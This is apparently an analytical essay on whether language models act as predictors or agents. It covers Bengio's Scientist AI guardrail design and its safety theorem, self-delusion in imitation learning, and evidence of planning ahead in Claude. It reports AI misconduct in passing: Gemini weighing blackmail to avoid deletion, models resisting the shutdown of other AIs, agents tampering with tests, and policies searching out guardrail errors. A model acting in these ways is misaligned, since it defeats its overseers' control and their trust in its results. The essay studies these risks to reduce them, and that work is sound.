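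A recent restatement, *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* (2026), describes models as seeking to minimize prediction error. On this account, an action is a belief that becomes more likely to be true because the predictor holds it, such as "I grab that glass of water". A goal is a belief that is already probable but depends on the predictor's actions, such as "I will be hydrated". The post applies this account to tests in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro recognized that a scenario was artificial and sometimes behaved unethically anyway. In one test, where it faced deletion and had material for blackmail, it wrote that this "perfectly fits the scenario". The post concludes that Gemini was completing the most coherent story. That is plausible, but a simulator with no feedback from the world would do the same. The post acknowledges that the theory lacks a full mathematical model.

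### Characters with real tools

Executing a predictor's outputs can make it dangerous even if it never acquires a preference about the future. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) attributes a chatbot's apparent goals, such as a wish to survive, to the many possible characters it could be playing, which the conversation gradually narrows down.

Shanahan and colleagues nevertheless warn against taking too much comfort in this. If the chatbot can send email, post on social media or use a bank account, the character's actions have real consequences. A user tricked into sending money has still lost it, even if the chatbot was "only playing a role". They also worry that a model with internet access might play a character familiar from science fiction, the AI that attacks people to protect itself, because its training text contains so many examples.

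This makes the character argument less reassuring, even if the goal does belong to a character, because the bank transfer is the same either way. Safety depends on how often the model plays harmful characters when it has tools, and on what the harness lets them do. Shanahan and colleagues limited their account to models that had only been pre-trained, and thought the distinction between simulator and character might start to break down after reinforcement learning.

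Tools also remove a safeguard that text provides, the ability to undo an output by going back. Shanahan and colleagues compare the possible continuations of a conversation to a tree, in which a user with a suitable interface can return to an earlier point and try another branch. To show that a chatbot playing twenty questions has not settled on an object, they suggest regenerating its final answer, which may then name a different object that also fits its earlier answers. A user can also regenerate a message that ordered a bank transfer, but doing so does not reverse the transfer.

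## The view that training on consequences makes the difference

A model's training may determine how often it orders fraudulent bank transfers and how hard those transfers are to prevent. A model trained to imitate people will order one when the context calls for a fraudster. A model rewarded for obtaining money might look for ways to obtain it in any context, and for ways around the safeguards.

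A commenter in an online discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a 2025 paper by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others, described this as a spectrum. The dangerous end is a system that takes many actions per second for years and is trained to raise a company's stock price. Current reinforcement learning of language models is far from that end because the tasks are shorter and less tightly coupled to the outside world. At the safe end, training scores the outputs themselves and ignores what they cause. The commenter allowed that a model could also become a dangerous agent without any reward for outcomes, by learning to copy the outputs of one.

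*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed argument of this kind. It concerns Scientist AI, LawZero's design for a predictor without goals. LawZero is a Montréal nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director. Bengio and his colleagues think that training models to imitate human text is a problem too. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, Bengio said that such imitation also gives models implicit goals. Models have disobeyed instructions in order to protect other AIs from being shut down, and Bengio finds this hard to explain by rewards but easy to explain as something a human would do. The design therefore tries to remove both imitation and rewards for outcomes.

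### Recording claims as claims

Next-token training on the sentence "The Earth is flat" makes a model more likely to write it. Before Scientist AI is trained on the sentence, software would convert it into a record that a particular source made this claim on a particular date. Bengio and colleagues call this record a communication act and call the conversion contextualization. They use a separate factual syntax for direct measurements, proven statements, the output of programs that actually ran, and hypotheses that the predictor has to evaluate.

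The predictor then learns to explain the records. Whenever a record contains a claim, a component called the Explainer must include the claim being true among the possible explanations. According to *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), if someone floods the internet with claims that the Earth is flat, the system should learn more about the people who make them, without necessarily becoming more likely to agree.

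Suppose an administrator's note says that nobody uses `old_site/` any more. With invented numbers, the predictor gave this a probability of 60% before reading the note, and the administrator would write such a note 90% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were false. By Bayes' rule, the probability rises to

0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3) ≈ 82%

If the administrator pastes the same sentence into every ticket, whether or not it is true, the probability stays at 60%. Next-token training would instead score a model on how well it predicted what the administrator wrote next.

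The predictor starts from a prior P₀, a probability distribution over possible worlds that favors simple explanations. Conditioning the prior on the dataset Dₙ gives the posterior Pₙ. Given a context x and a statement y, the predictor returns a probability Q(y | x), and training minimizes an objective J that is zero only when Q matches Pₙ on every question. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest, even if some of its answers are wrong, when those answers depend on the prior and the data and not on their effects.

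All this requires the factual syntax to keep its intended meaning in subjects such as history and psychology, where nearly every record is something somebody said. Bengio and colleagues argue that it will, because one fact can explain many people's claims, which makes the explanation shorter. But they treat this as an assumption to be tested. They have not specified an algorithm for the conversion, and they would not start from an existing language model.

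### Training without a score for effects

Consequence-invariant training must not reward a predictor for the real or predicted effects of its answers, whether through the objective, the rule that updates the weights, or the choice of which saved version to keep. Rewards from a simulated terminal would therefore break the rule, as would rewards from a real one. Choosing the saved version that made the fewest errors after release would also break it, since similar selection led Krueger and colleagues' small systems to make their targets easier to predict.

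Bengio and colleagues also define the property mathematically. They consider two futures that are equally probable given the past, and swap their labels everywhere. The training process is consequence-invariant if it treats a predictor and the version of it with the labels swapped alike. A process that rewarded predictors for bringing about one of the futures would treat them differently.

In their example, a marker moves one step left or right along a line. If the released probability of a move to the right is between 1/4 and 3/4, it becomes the actual probability, so every forecast in that range is accurate. A predictor could drive the marker to position 10 while staying accurate, by forecasting 3/4 whenever the marker is left of 10 and 1/4 whenever it is right of 10. A predictor that respects the mirror symmetry cannot do this, because if it forecasts 3/4 at position 5, it must forecast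 1/4 at −5, and at 0 it must forecast 1/2.

It could still drive the marker to 0, because that strategy is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues point out that the protection depends on how many such symmetries there are for the outcome, which they do not analyze. A mirror image is much easier to find for a position on a line than for the deletion of a customer's files.

Their rules also allow the observed effects of one predictor to enter the training data of the next. Each training run can then be consequence-invariant even though the runs together form a retraining loop like the lending bank's. The formal safety argument covers only a single run, so it doesn't show where the series will end up.

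### Forecasting the effects of a forecast

A predictor that has to warn people about harmful outputs must be able to forecast what its own outputs will cause. The 2025 paper suggested asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the predictor did not exist or had no influence. The newer design treats a released answer as an intervention. If Q̃ stands for the answer that the system releases, then

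Q(y | x, do(Q̃ = q))

is the predicted probability of y if the system were to release q. Setting the answer this way can change what the predictor expects of the future, but not what it believes about the past.

An accurate predictor would estimate that 10% of the bank's borrowers will default if the bank acts on a forecast of 0.1, and 90% if it acts on a forecast of 0.9. Training scores each estimate by how well it matches the posterior. It never involves releasing the two forecasts and comparing their losses, so it doesn't reward the predictor for favoring the future that is easier to predict.

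Bengio and colleagues leave the choice between the two forecasts to the harness, which they call a scaffold, and require it to use explicit, audited criteria, such as lower predicted harm. If no forecast would be accurate once released, the harness can release the one that comes closest. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing the forecast that commits to the least about the future. In either case, people can read the rule and object to it. But how well the rule works depends on how accurate the forecasts are, and Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that getting accurate answers to such what-if questions is an open problem.

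The guardrail, the part of the harness that blocks harmful outputs, relies on the same kind of question. Designers name a harmful event H, such as the loss of a customer's data. The predictor estimates the probability of H if the output is released and if it is withheld. The guardrail converts each probability p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and withholds the output if releasing it would raise the log-odds of H by a threshold α or more. For example, if a release would raise the probability of data loss from 1% to 4%, the log-odds would rise by about 1.4, so a guardrail with α = 0.7, which corresponds to a doubling of the odds, would block it.

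Small risks can add up because the guardrail checks each release separately. If a thousand releases each raised the log-odds of H by 0.01 and these increases accumulated, the guardrail would pass them all, and the odds of H would grow by a factor of about 22,000. Bengio and colleagues therefore have to assume separately that a perfect posterior behind this guardrail would be safe over the whole period of use.

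### The bound on dangerous predictors

Under that assumption, a predictor that matched the posterior exactly would be safe. Real training stops short of that, and the main theorem concerns the imperfect predictors it passes through on the way. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit, compared with a system that never answers. They sort predictors into narrow bands of similar loss and define two quantities:

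- R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the networks' weights are random.
- C_bad is a limit on how much training can multiply that fraction within a band.

The theorem states that at every step of training

P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The proof is short. After training, the dangerous fraction of each band is at most C_bad times what it was before, and therefore at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall probability is an average over the bands, so it can't exceed C_bad × R_shell either.

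Suppose that R_shell is one in a billion and C_bad is 1,000. The probability of getting a dangerous predictor is then at most one in a million. But if training could multiply the dangerous fraction by a billion, the bound would be 1, which rules nothing out. A weak preference could do this if training applied it often enough. If each step multiplied the odds of a dangerous predictor by 1.1, 218 steps would turn odds of one in a billion into roughly even odds. Rewarding outcomes could create such a preference if the rewarded outcomes also made H more likely.

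The theorem holds for any training process with a finite C_bad, so the case for safety depends on whether the two quantities are small. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either one directly. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, calls the chance of a dangerous system extremely small "under clearly stated conditions". Those conditions include both quantities being small, which the paper supports with plausibility arguments but no measurements.

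The argument for R_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor that checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot. For the chatbot to seriously harm 100 users, the predictor might have to misjudge 100 critical replies to each user, or 10,000 in all. If one predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They call this number illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

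Independence is a poor assumption for neural networks, because a network uses the same weights to answer every question. One blind spot, such as judging any reply that sounds encouraging to be safe, could produce all 10,000 errors. If one predictor in a hundred had that blind spot, R_shell would be about 0.01, and with C_bad at 1,000 the bound would be 10. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that predictors with harmful errors can stop being rare if those errors lie in directions where networks vary widely with little effect on the loss. They partly guard against this by requiring a minimum share of safety questions in training, so that such errors do affect the loss.

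A commenter on the 2025 paper said that people would not consider it safer than ordinary training to draw a network's weights at random until the loss happened to be low. R_shell limits how often that procedure would yield a dangerous predictor, so anyone who shares the commenter's intuition should doubt that R_shell is tiny.

Bengio and colleagues argue that C_bad should be small because no training signal indicates which predictors are dangerous. Training could favor dangerous predictors only if dangerousness happened to correlate with something training does respond to, such as gradient size. They propose testing for such a correlation by checking whether these features predict a proxy for dangerousness among networks with similar loss. Red-teamers could also search narrow loss bands for dangerous predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would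 not prove it.

### Goals and knowledge hidden in the weights

A network might become what researchers call an inner optimizer, meaning it learns to search for ways to achieve a goal of its own that nothing in training rewarded. Bengio and colleagues reply that an inner optimizer would have to give the same coordinated wrong answers about safety as any other dangerous predictor, so the bound already covers it. It would also gain nothing in the current run by manipulating future data, since the dataset is fixed.

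The reply is correct about the inequality, but it turns the objection into a question about C_bad. Training might favor networks that pursue goals, even without any signal about consequences, if those networks also happened to be better at explaining data about people who pursue goals. Consequence-invariance gives no direct reason to expect this, but does not rule it out. Bengio and colleagues allow for such accidental correlations and expect them to be weak.

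Another objection is that a model might know something that does not appear in its answers. The problem of getting it to report what its hidden states represent is called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). In Scientist AI, the Explainer must state its reasons in ordinary language, and the predictor assigns each one a probability, which feeds into the final answer. A plausible reason that did not support the conclusion would make the probabilities inconsistent and so raise the loss. The summary of a talk by Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, describes the hoped-for result as a system that may withhold knowledge but will not lie.

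That describes the ideal better than a trained network. Bengio and colleagues concede that some internal representations might be impossible to put into words, and that an inner optimizer could give coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. They argue that it would then either reveal its goals in the explanations or have to maintain a coordinated pattern of errors, so the assurance again depends on R_shell and C_bad.

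### Agents built on the predictor

Critics of the 2025 paper thought it distinguished too sharply between agents and other systems. One commenter pointed out that anyone can train a network to classify chess moves by quality, and that the network becomes an agent as soon as someone labels its outputs "moves". The defender who had described the spectrum replied that powerful agents are worrying because their outputs are selected to cause certain outcomes, even when people try to prevent those outcomes. An oracle's answers depend on what is true, and if people decide to use an answer differently, the oracle doesn't change it to get the same result.

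This defends the predictor, but not every system that contains one. A chess move is good because it makes winning more likely, so a program that always plays the highest-rated move chooses moves for their effects. A harness could do the same with commands by using the predictor to estimate how likely each is to free disk space, then running the one with the highest estimate. The system would then plan for effects even if the predictor had no preference about the result. Bengio and colleagues accept that a system built around their predictor may be an agent, but their design puts the agency in code that people can inspect.

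The same critic worried that several models of the world might fit the data equally well, and that a very capable system could then pick the one whose answers suited it. The posterior averages over all such models, weighted by their prior probabilities, so a predictor that picked one would depart from the posterior, and J would penalize it. In practice, the penalty helps only if training covers the questions on which the models disagree.

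LawZero intends to build agents. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio described using the predictor to estimate how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, then turning those estimates into a policy for choosing actions. Bengio also warned that if a policy is trained separately from its guardrail, a clever policy could find the cases that the guardrail gets wrong, much as users find prompts that get past a chatbot's safety training. If a guardrail wrongly approved one harmful action in 10,000 and its errors were independent, a policy that tried 50,000 different harmful actions would have a better than 99% chance of getting at least one approved. Bengio proposes having the predictor estimate how reliable its answers are and reject a question when its answer is unreliable. This works only if the reliability estimates are accurate even on the inputs that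 a policy has found by searching.

The formal argument does not extend to such agents. Bengio and colleagues also leave out

- people who deliberately misuse an honest predictor;
- isolated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power;
- hazards that the data do not reveal, since the theorem measures risk by the posterior;
- a prior or dataset that someone has designed to produce harmful answers;
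- inputs designed to fool the system, such as instructions hidden in a web page;
- several predictors that interact.

Bengio and colleagues allow the predictor to use tools under strict conditions. The predictor may use a tool result only as information for the current question, and any component that learns to choose tool calls should be scored on how much those calls improve the predictions. Outcome training, such as OpenAI's for codex-1, breaks these conditions because it selects weights for the consequences of their outputs. They write that training the predictor on its own interactions, with feedback from their effects, "leaves the setting analyzed here".

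The inequality could still hold for such an agent, but the main reason to expect a small C_bad would no longer apply. A model fresh from pre-training and connected to a shell would not satisfy the premises either. Its training may have contained no signal about consequences, but it learned to imitate raw text by people with goals, and a harness that runs whatever it writes has no guardrail. This does not show that either system is dangerous. Rewarding an agent when its tests pass pushes it toward whatever makes them pass, and only experiments can show how often that includes something harmful.

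## Why choosing an action is not the same as predicting one

Developers have a reason to reward outcomes despite the risk. A model that imitates experts can act poorly even if it predicts them perfectly, and training it on more recordings of the same kind does not help. Two small games show where the errors come from.

### An expert who knows where the prize is

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) describes a game with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog, with both arrangements equally likely. An expert knows which box contains the prize and always opens it. A model learns from records of many such games. Each record includes the box the expert opened (A) and what was inside, but not the location of the prize (θ).

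The model predicts this expert as well as anyone could without knowing θ. Before the expert moves,

P(A = 1) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½

Once the expert has opened box 1, Bayes' rule gives the location of the prize:

P(θ = 1 | A = 1) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1

The predicted chance of a prize is then

P(prize | A = 1) = 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1

This is correct, because the expert never finds a frog.

Suppose a harness lets the model choose a box. The model samples from its prediction of the expert, which amounts to tossing a coin, and gets box 1. Its context now reads exactly like the record of an expert who opened box 1, so it predicts a prize with probability 1, as it would have for box 2 if it had drawn that instead.

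A coin toss carries no information about where the prize is. The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention, which cuts the link from θ to A and leaves the probability of θ where it was:

P(θ = 1 | do(A = 1)) = P(θ = 1) = ½

P(prize | do(A = 1)) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½

Ortega and colleagues call the error self-delusion. The model has learned nothing false about its training data, because 1 is the right answer to a question about experts. A larger model trained on more records would give the same answer.

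The same problem arises with the careful administrators' logs. If their deletions never led to complaints because they had asked their colleagues first, a model trained on those logs would predict no complaints about deleting `old_site/`, even if it hadn't asked anyone.

### When the problem vanishes

Self-delusion requires a hidden cause that affects both the expert's choice and the result. If the records include the prize's location, and the model is also told the location when it plays, conditioning and intervening give the same answer and the model opens the right box.

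The problem is also smaller when the model's observations reveal most of what the expert knew. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) describes a robotics case in which one agent learned to drive knowing the exact layout of the scene, and a second agent imitated it using only a camera. This can work because a camera shows much of the layout. An agent that lists a directory's contents and checks for recent edits before deleting it can likewise learn much of what the expert knew, though not what colleagues said in a meeting.

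The direction of cause and effect matters too. If a host secretly puts the prize into whichever box the player opens, then opening box 1 causes the prize to be there, and the probability that it is there is 1 even under intervention. The records of this game would look exactly like those of the expert's game, so a model could not infer from them which calculation to use.

Self-delusion can persist over many rounds despite evidence against it. Ortega and colleagues simulated a slot machine with five arms, where the best arm paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knew which arm was best pulled it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. In one run, a model that imitated this expert and conditioned on its own choices pulled arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, although arm 1 was the best and arm 3 paid out only five times.

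If the model conditions on its own choices, each pull of arm 3 multiplies the odds that arm 3 rather than arm 1 is the best by 0.6/0.1, or 6. Getting no payout from that pull multiplies the odds by 0.25/0.75, or ⅓, so they double even when the model loses. When the model treated its choices as interventions, it learned only from the payouts and ended up mostly pulling the best arm in all three runs shown, compared with one of three when it conditioned on its choices.

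In ordinary text, the hidden cause is whatever the writer knew or intended. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that does not know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name a paper's author usually know who wrote it, so the model may treat its own guess as evidence that Maxwell did and build on it in later sentences. Ortega and colleagues expect this error to be small when the context reveals what the writer knew, and large when the context is ambiguous and the model cannot gather more information.

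One proposed remedy is counterfactual teaching. During training, the model chooses an action and the game continues from there. The expert then reveals what they would have done, and the loss scores the model's prediction of the expert's action. The model still learns to predict observations from what actually happens. After enough of this training, the model treats its own past actions as interventions when it assigns probabilities.

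This requires an expert who is present during training. Recordings are not enough, because once the model's action differs from the recorded one, the recording no longer shows what would have happened next. Another recording that begins with the model's action may come from a game with a different hidden cause. Ortega and colleagues called learning from recordings alone an open problem. According to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), later methods for experts who know a fixed hidden context still needed an expert or a simulator that could respond during training.

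### A player that underrates its own next moves

Douglas and colleagues found a related error that can occur without any hidden fact about the world. In their game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times in a row. Three diamonds always win. Starting with a diamond and choosing a heart later always loses. Starting with a heart gives a 50% chance of winning, whatever the player chooses afterwards. The best strategy is therefore to choose three diamonds.

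Suppose a model learns from players who choose at random. A random player who starts with a diamond wins a quarter of the time, and one who starts with a heart wins half the time. To turn the predictor into a player, someone conditions it on winning, which means asking what the first card was in games that the player won:

P(diamond | win) = (½ × ¼) / (½ × ¼ + ½ × ½) = ⅓

The model therefore starts with a heart two-thirds of the time. Yet it would be certain to win if it started with a diamond, because every winning game that began with a diamond continued with two more. It avoids the diamond because random players usually failed to win after starting with one. The model chooses its first move as if a less competent player were going to make its later moves, which Douglas and colleagues call predictor-policy incoherence.

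They then consider retraining the model on the games it wins. The model always wins after a diamond and wins half the time after a heart, so each round of retraining doubles the odds of a diamond. This gives the following values.

| Player | Probability of starting with a diamond | Expected reward (1 for a win) |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Model conditioned on winning | 1/3 | 2/3 |
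| After one round of retraining | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| After two rounds | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| After three rounds | 4/5 | 9/10 |
| After four rounds | 8/9 | 17/18 |

Conditioning on winning makes the first choice worse, but it improves the later choices so much that the expected reward still rises from 3/8 to 2/3. Only retraining corrects the first choice.

Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to an optimal strategy in any game of this kind with finitely many states, actions and moves, where the player either wins or loses at the end. In a game with a single move, the probability of an action after k rounds is proportional to its original probability times its chance of winning to the power k. If one action wins 90% of the time and another 80%, the odds in favor of the better one are multiplied by 1.125 each round, and by about 360 over 50 rounds. For longer games, the proof works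 backwards from the last move. Later moves approach the best play whatever the first move was, so each first move's chance of winning approaches the highest value it can have, and the strategy converges on the best first move as it does in a single-move game.

The proof assumes that the model fits the winning games perfectly each time it is retrained and that it initially gives every action some probability. The second assumption is needed because retraining cannot find a strategy that the model never tries.

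The experiments used small transformers, the type of network behind language models. One had to open a padlock with 15 switches. The first ten positions of the code were the same in every game, while the last five varied and only the experts knew them. After training on the experts' games, the model was far too confident that its own settings would open the lock. The researchers then trained it on its own attempts, labeled as successes or failures, and a measure of the gap between its predictions and the true probabilities fell from 1.39 to 0.18. Its accuracy in finding the code rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, so it had mostly learned how often it would fail.

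Another experiment used a Decision Transformer, which learns from games labeled with their results and then plays with the label set to a win. The researchers trained it on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, then fine-tuned it twice on games it played against a random opponent. With a draw counted as half a win, its average score when it moved first rose from 0.71 to 0.83. But its measured incoherence fell from 4.48 to 4.05 and then rose to 4.63. Their theory predicts that incoherence will vanish only in the limit, so this result does not contradict the proof, but it gives little evidence that the model played better because it was less incoherent.

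In the same experiment, retraining put a goal into the model's weights that had previously been only in the prompt. Without the label that asked for a win, the original model scored 0.57 when it moved first. After one round of fine-tuning, it scored 0.73 without the label, slightly more than the original model had scored with it. Removing the label from the prompt therefore no longer removed the better play.

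### How the two training signals treat an early choice

Next-token training uses fixed records of other players' games, so the best prediction gives the diamond a probability of ½ as the first card, regardless of how those games turned out. Training therefore cannot favor the diamond for its consequences.

In outcome training, the model produces the whole sequence y itself and then receives a reward r(y). A standard method, the policy gradient, changes the weights in the direction

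E[(r(y) − b) × Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)]

where x is the prompt, π is the model's probability for a token, and ∇ log π is the change in the weights that makes that token more likely. The baseline b is typically an estimate of the average reward. The reward arrives only at the end, but it multiplies the term for every token in the sequence. An early token therefore gets credit or blame for what happened after it.

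In the card game, let p be the model's probability of starting with a diamond, and q its probability of choosing each further diamond. The expected reward is

J = p q² + (1 − p)/2

so raising p changes J at a rate of q² − ½. At the start q is ½ and this rate is −¼, so outcome training initially makes the diamond less likely, just as conditioning did. Meanwhile raising q always increases J, and once q passes about 0.71, training starts to favor the diamond. How much credit the first card gets depends on how this model will play the rest of the game, whereas in the records it depended on how random players did.

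The two kinds of training differ in more than their loss functions. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and b is 0, failures contribute nothing to the formula, and it reduces to next-token training on the model's own successes. Fine-tuning on successful trajectories, which Anthropic describes for Claude, can therefore work much like outcome training if the model generated those trajectories itself.

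It also matters whether developers keep the failures, as the two games show:

| Training | Predicted chance of a prize in the box the model opened | Probability of starting with a diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token training on other players' games | 1, which is wrong | 1/3 when conditioned on winning |
| Next-token training on all of the model's own games | 1/2, which is right | Stays at 1/3 |
| Next-token training on the games it won | 1, which is wrong | Approaches 1 |
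| Policy gradient | Not trained directly | Approaches 1 |

Correcting self-delusion therefore requires training the model on the results of its own choices, but the training doesn't have to favor some results over others. If a model is trained on all its own games, half of them contain frogs, and it learns the right probability. Such training is compatible with the rules for Scientist AI, which let a new predictor learn from the observed effects of an earlier one. Training only on the games the model won would preserve the delusion, because none of them contains a frog.

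Correcting the first card is different because it requires favoring choices that led to a win, which means selecting for effects. This selection favors whatever the developers count as a win, including tests that pass only because the agent tampered with them. So the feedback that makes an imitator competent over several steps also undermines the argument that a predictor has no stake in what happens.

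Douglas and colleagues suggest that developers could deliberately leave these flaws in place to keep powerful models from carrying out certain kinds of plans. Incoherence might work, because it makes a model avoid strategies that need several good moves in a row. Self-delusion is a much worse safeguard. A model that predicts no complaints because careful administrators never received any has no reason to stop before it deletes the directory.

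### Signs of these errors in language models

Experiments on language models have found errors that resemble both kinds, but they do not compare a model's forecast after its own action with its forecast after an expert takes the same action.

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, tested what happens when a model imitates someone who already knows the answer. They had a seven-billion-parameter model solve mathematics problems with and without the solution in view, then fine-tuned separate copies of it on 800 correct answers of each kind. The original model scored 54.8% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. It scored 51.0% after training on answers written without the solution, and 20.2% after training on answers written with it.

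In a related comparison, answers written with the solution in view contained about 9 words such as "wait" and "maybe", compared with 183 in answers written without it. Kim and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to copy confidence that depended on information it would not have. Answers written with the solution in view were also about 2,000 tokens long instead of 12,000, which makes the cause harder to isolate. The model lost the habit of checking its work, which is not quite the same as treating its own guess as evidence. When Kim and colleagues instead used GRPO, a policy-gradient method that rewarded correct answers, the score rose slightly, to 56.0%.

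According to a theoretical result in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a student that imitates a teacher without seeing the teacher's extra information can at best match the teacher's average behavior over all the possible values of that information. In the two-box example, that average is to choose each box half the time.

*PAST* (2026) gives an extreme case. A student writes random bits and succeeds only if they are all the same, which for ten bits has a 1 in 512 chance. The teacher sees the student's finished string and recommends its last bit at every position, so following the teacher always succeeds. But the student can't see the last bit while writing, so each recommendation looks random, and learning to imitate the teacher leaves the student writing random bits. Rewarding successful strings would instead favor repeating the previous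 bit.

A small language model has also behaved like the deluded slot-machine player. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemma 2 models a choice of ten buttons and a history of earlier presses with their rewards. The smallest model, with two billion parameters, tended to press whichever button appeared most often in the history, even if its rewards were low. When the history contained up to ten repetitions, it did so 70% of the time, and reinforcement learning reduced this to 35%. The 27-billion-parameter model mostly avoided the error. The researchers had constructed the histories from random choices, so the small model may simply have been copying a pattern.

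Imitation worked well in the same study when the expert had no hidden knowledge. Schmied and colleagues fine-tuned the small model on the choices of UCB, an algorithm that picks buttons using only the visible history of presses and rewards. The model then performed about as well as UCB, as the theory predicts.

A model can also treat its earlier mistakes as evidence that it is continuing the text of an error-prone writer. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had models keep a running sum over many turns and inserted wrong answers into their earlier replies. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models did much better with long error-free histories, but errors in the history still made them less accurate.

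Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made these models focus on the task instead of on continuing the text, or that the models worked out each turn afresh. Removing older turns also helped models that did not reason first, which supports the second explanation. Sinha and colleagues also examined published records of failed agent runs and judged that about 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures on three benchmarks looked similar, although they note that such judgments are subjective.

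Evidence on whether current agents underrate their own later moves is mixed. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked ten models after every tool call how likely they were to complete a programming task. The models were generally overconfident, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models became more so as they worked. This is the opposite of what we would expect from the card game. Confidence that grows as a model takes more of its own steps would be consistent with self-delusion, but the experiment was not designed to test for it.

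Runtime forecasts err in the other direction. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked three recent agents how long each of 222 tasks would take them, then timed them in separate runs. GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts were too long for 83% of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's for 66% and Claude Fable 5.1's for 63%. All three had a median forecast of 15 minutes, while their median runtimes were 6, 10 and 13 minutes.

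Both results could arise if the models were partly predicting people instead of themselves. A language model's training text includes many experts who succeed more often than it does and take longer, whereas the card game's records came from players who were worse than the model. Predicting people cannot be the whole explanation, because in a preliminary study Sol and an earlier Fable model estimated that a skilled professional would take three to four times longer than they would.

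## How far ahead models plan when writing prose and code

A model can prepare for a word it will write later without stating a prediction. The best-known evidence comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025), which studied rhyming in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024.

### A rhyme chosen at the line break

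Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and its most likely second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model that picks one token at a time could write most of that line without planning the rhyme, then choose a last word that both rhymes and makes sense. The researchers expected Haiku to improvise in this way.

To see what Haiku computed, researchers trained a second network to imitate part of each of its layers. The second network has 30 million units, called features, and only a few are active at any one time. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as a word or a sound. At the line break after "grab it", before Haiku had written any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active.

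When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model tended to end the line with "habit" instead. It also changed the earlier words, replacing "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit, with wording that suited a habit. The researchers also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems, and in 70% of cases the model ended its line with the inserted word. After a first line about moonlight, for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which reads naturally but does not rhyme. In the carrot poem, inserting "green" had an effect only when done at the line break.

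This is text lookahead in the full sense, because the hidden states represented a later word and the earlier words depended on it. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the second network may have had no feature for the planned word. They also say that their method satisfactorily explains only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

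### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Next-token training scores each position only on the token that follows, so it is not obvious why a model would prepare a rhyme a line early. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two explanations. In pre-caching, the model computes something useless for the present token but useful for a later one. Breadcrumbs are features the model computes because they help with the present token, and they happen to help with later ones too.

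Training can reward pre-caching because later positions read the hidden states of earlier ones. Let ℓⱼ be the loss at position j, and θᵢ the weights as the model uses them at position i. The gradient that training follows is the sum

Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ, over all j ≥ i

The terms with j = i improve the prediction at position i, while those with j > i adjust the computation at that position to improve later predictions. The short-horizon argument still holds because it concerns only the model's outputs.

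Wu and colleagues removed the terms with j > i, a method they call myopic training, and measured how much worse the resulting models were. They first built a task in which pre-caching helps. At each position, a small network receives a random number x and usually has to repeat it. With probability p, it must instead output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. Computing ten sines at once is hard for a two-layer network, so it helps to compute each one when its number arrives.

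With p at 0.01, a stored sine has only about a 10% chance of ever being needed, but the normally trained network still learned to store it. Its error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopically trained network and 1.26 for always answering zero.

On ordinary text, by contrast, myopic training barely worsened the predictions of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, so the features that helped with the current token were nearly all that later tokens needed. The effect was no longer negligible for Pythia 2.8B, a larger open model, which suggests that pre-caching becomes more important with size.

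### Rhymes that a probe can read but the model does not use

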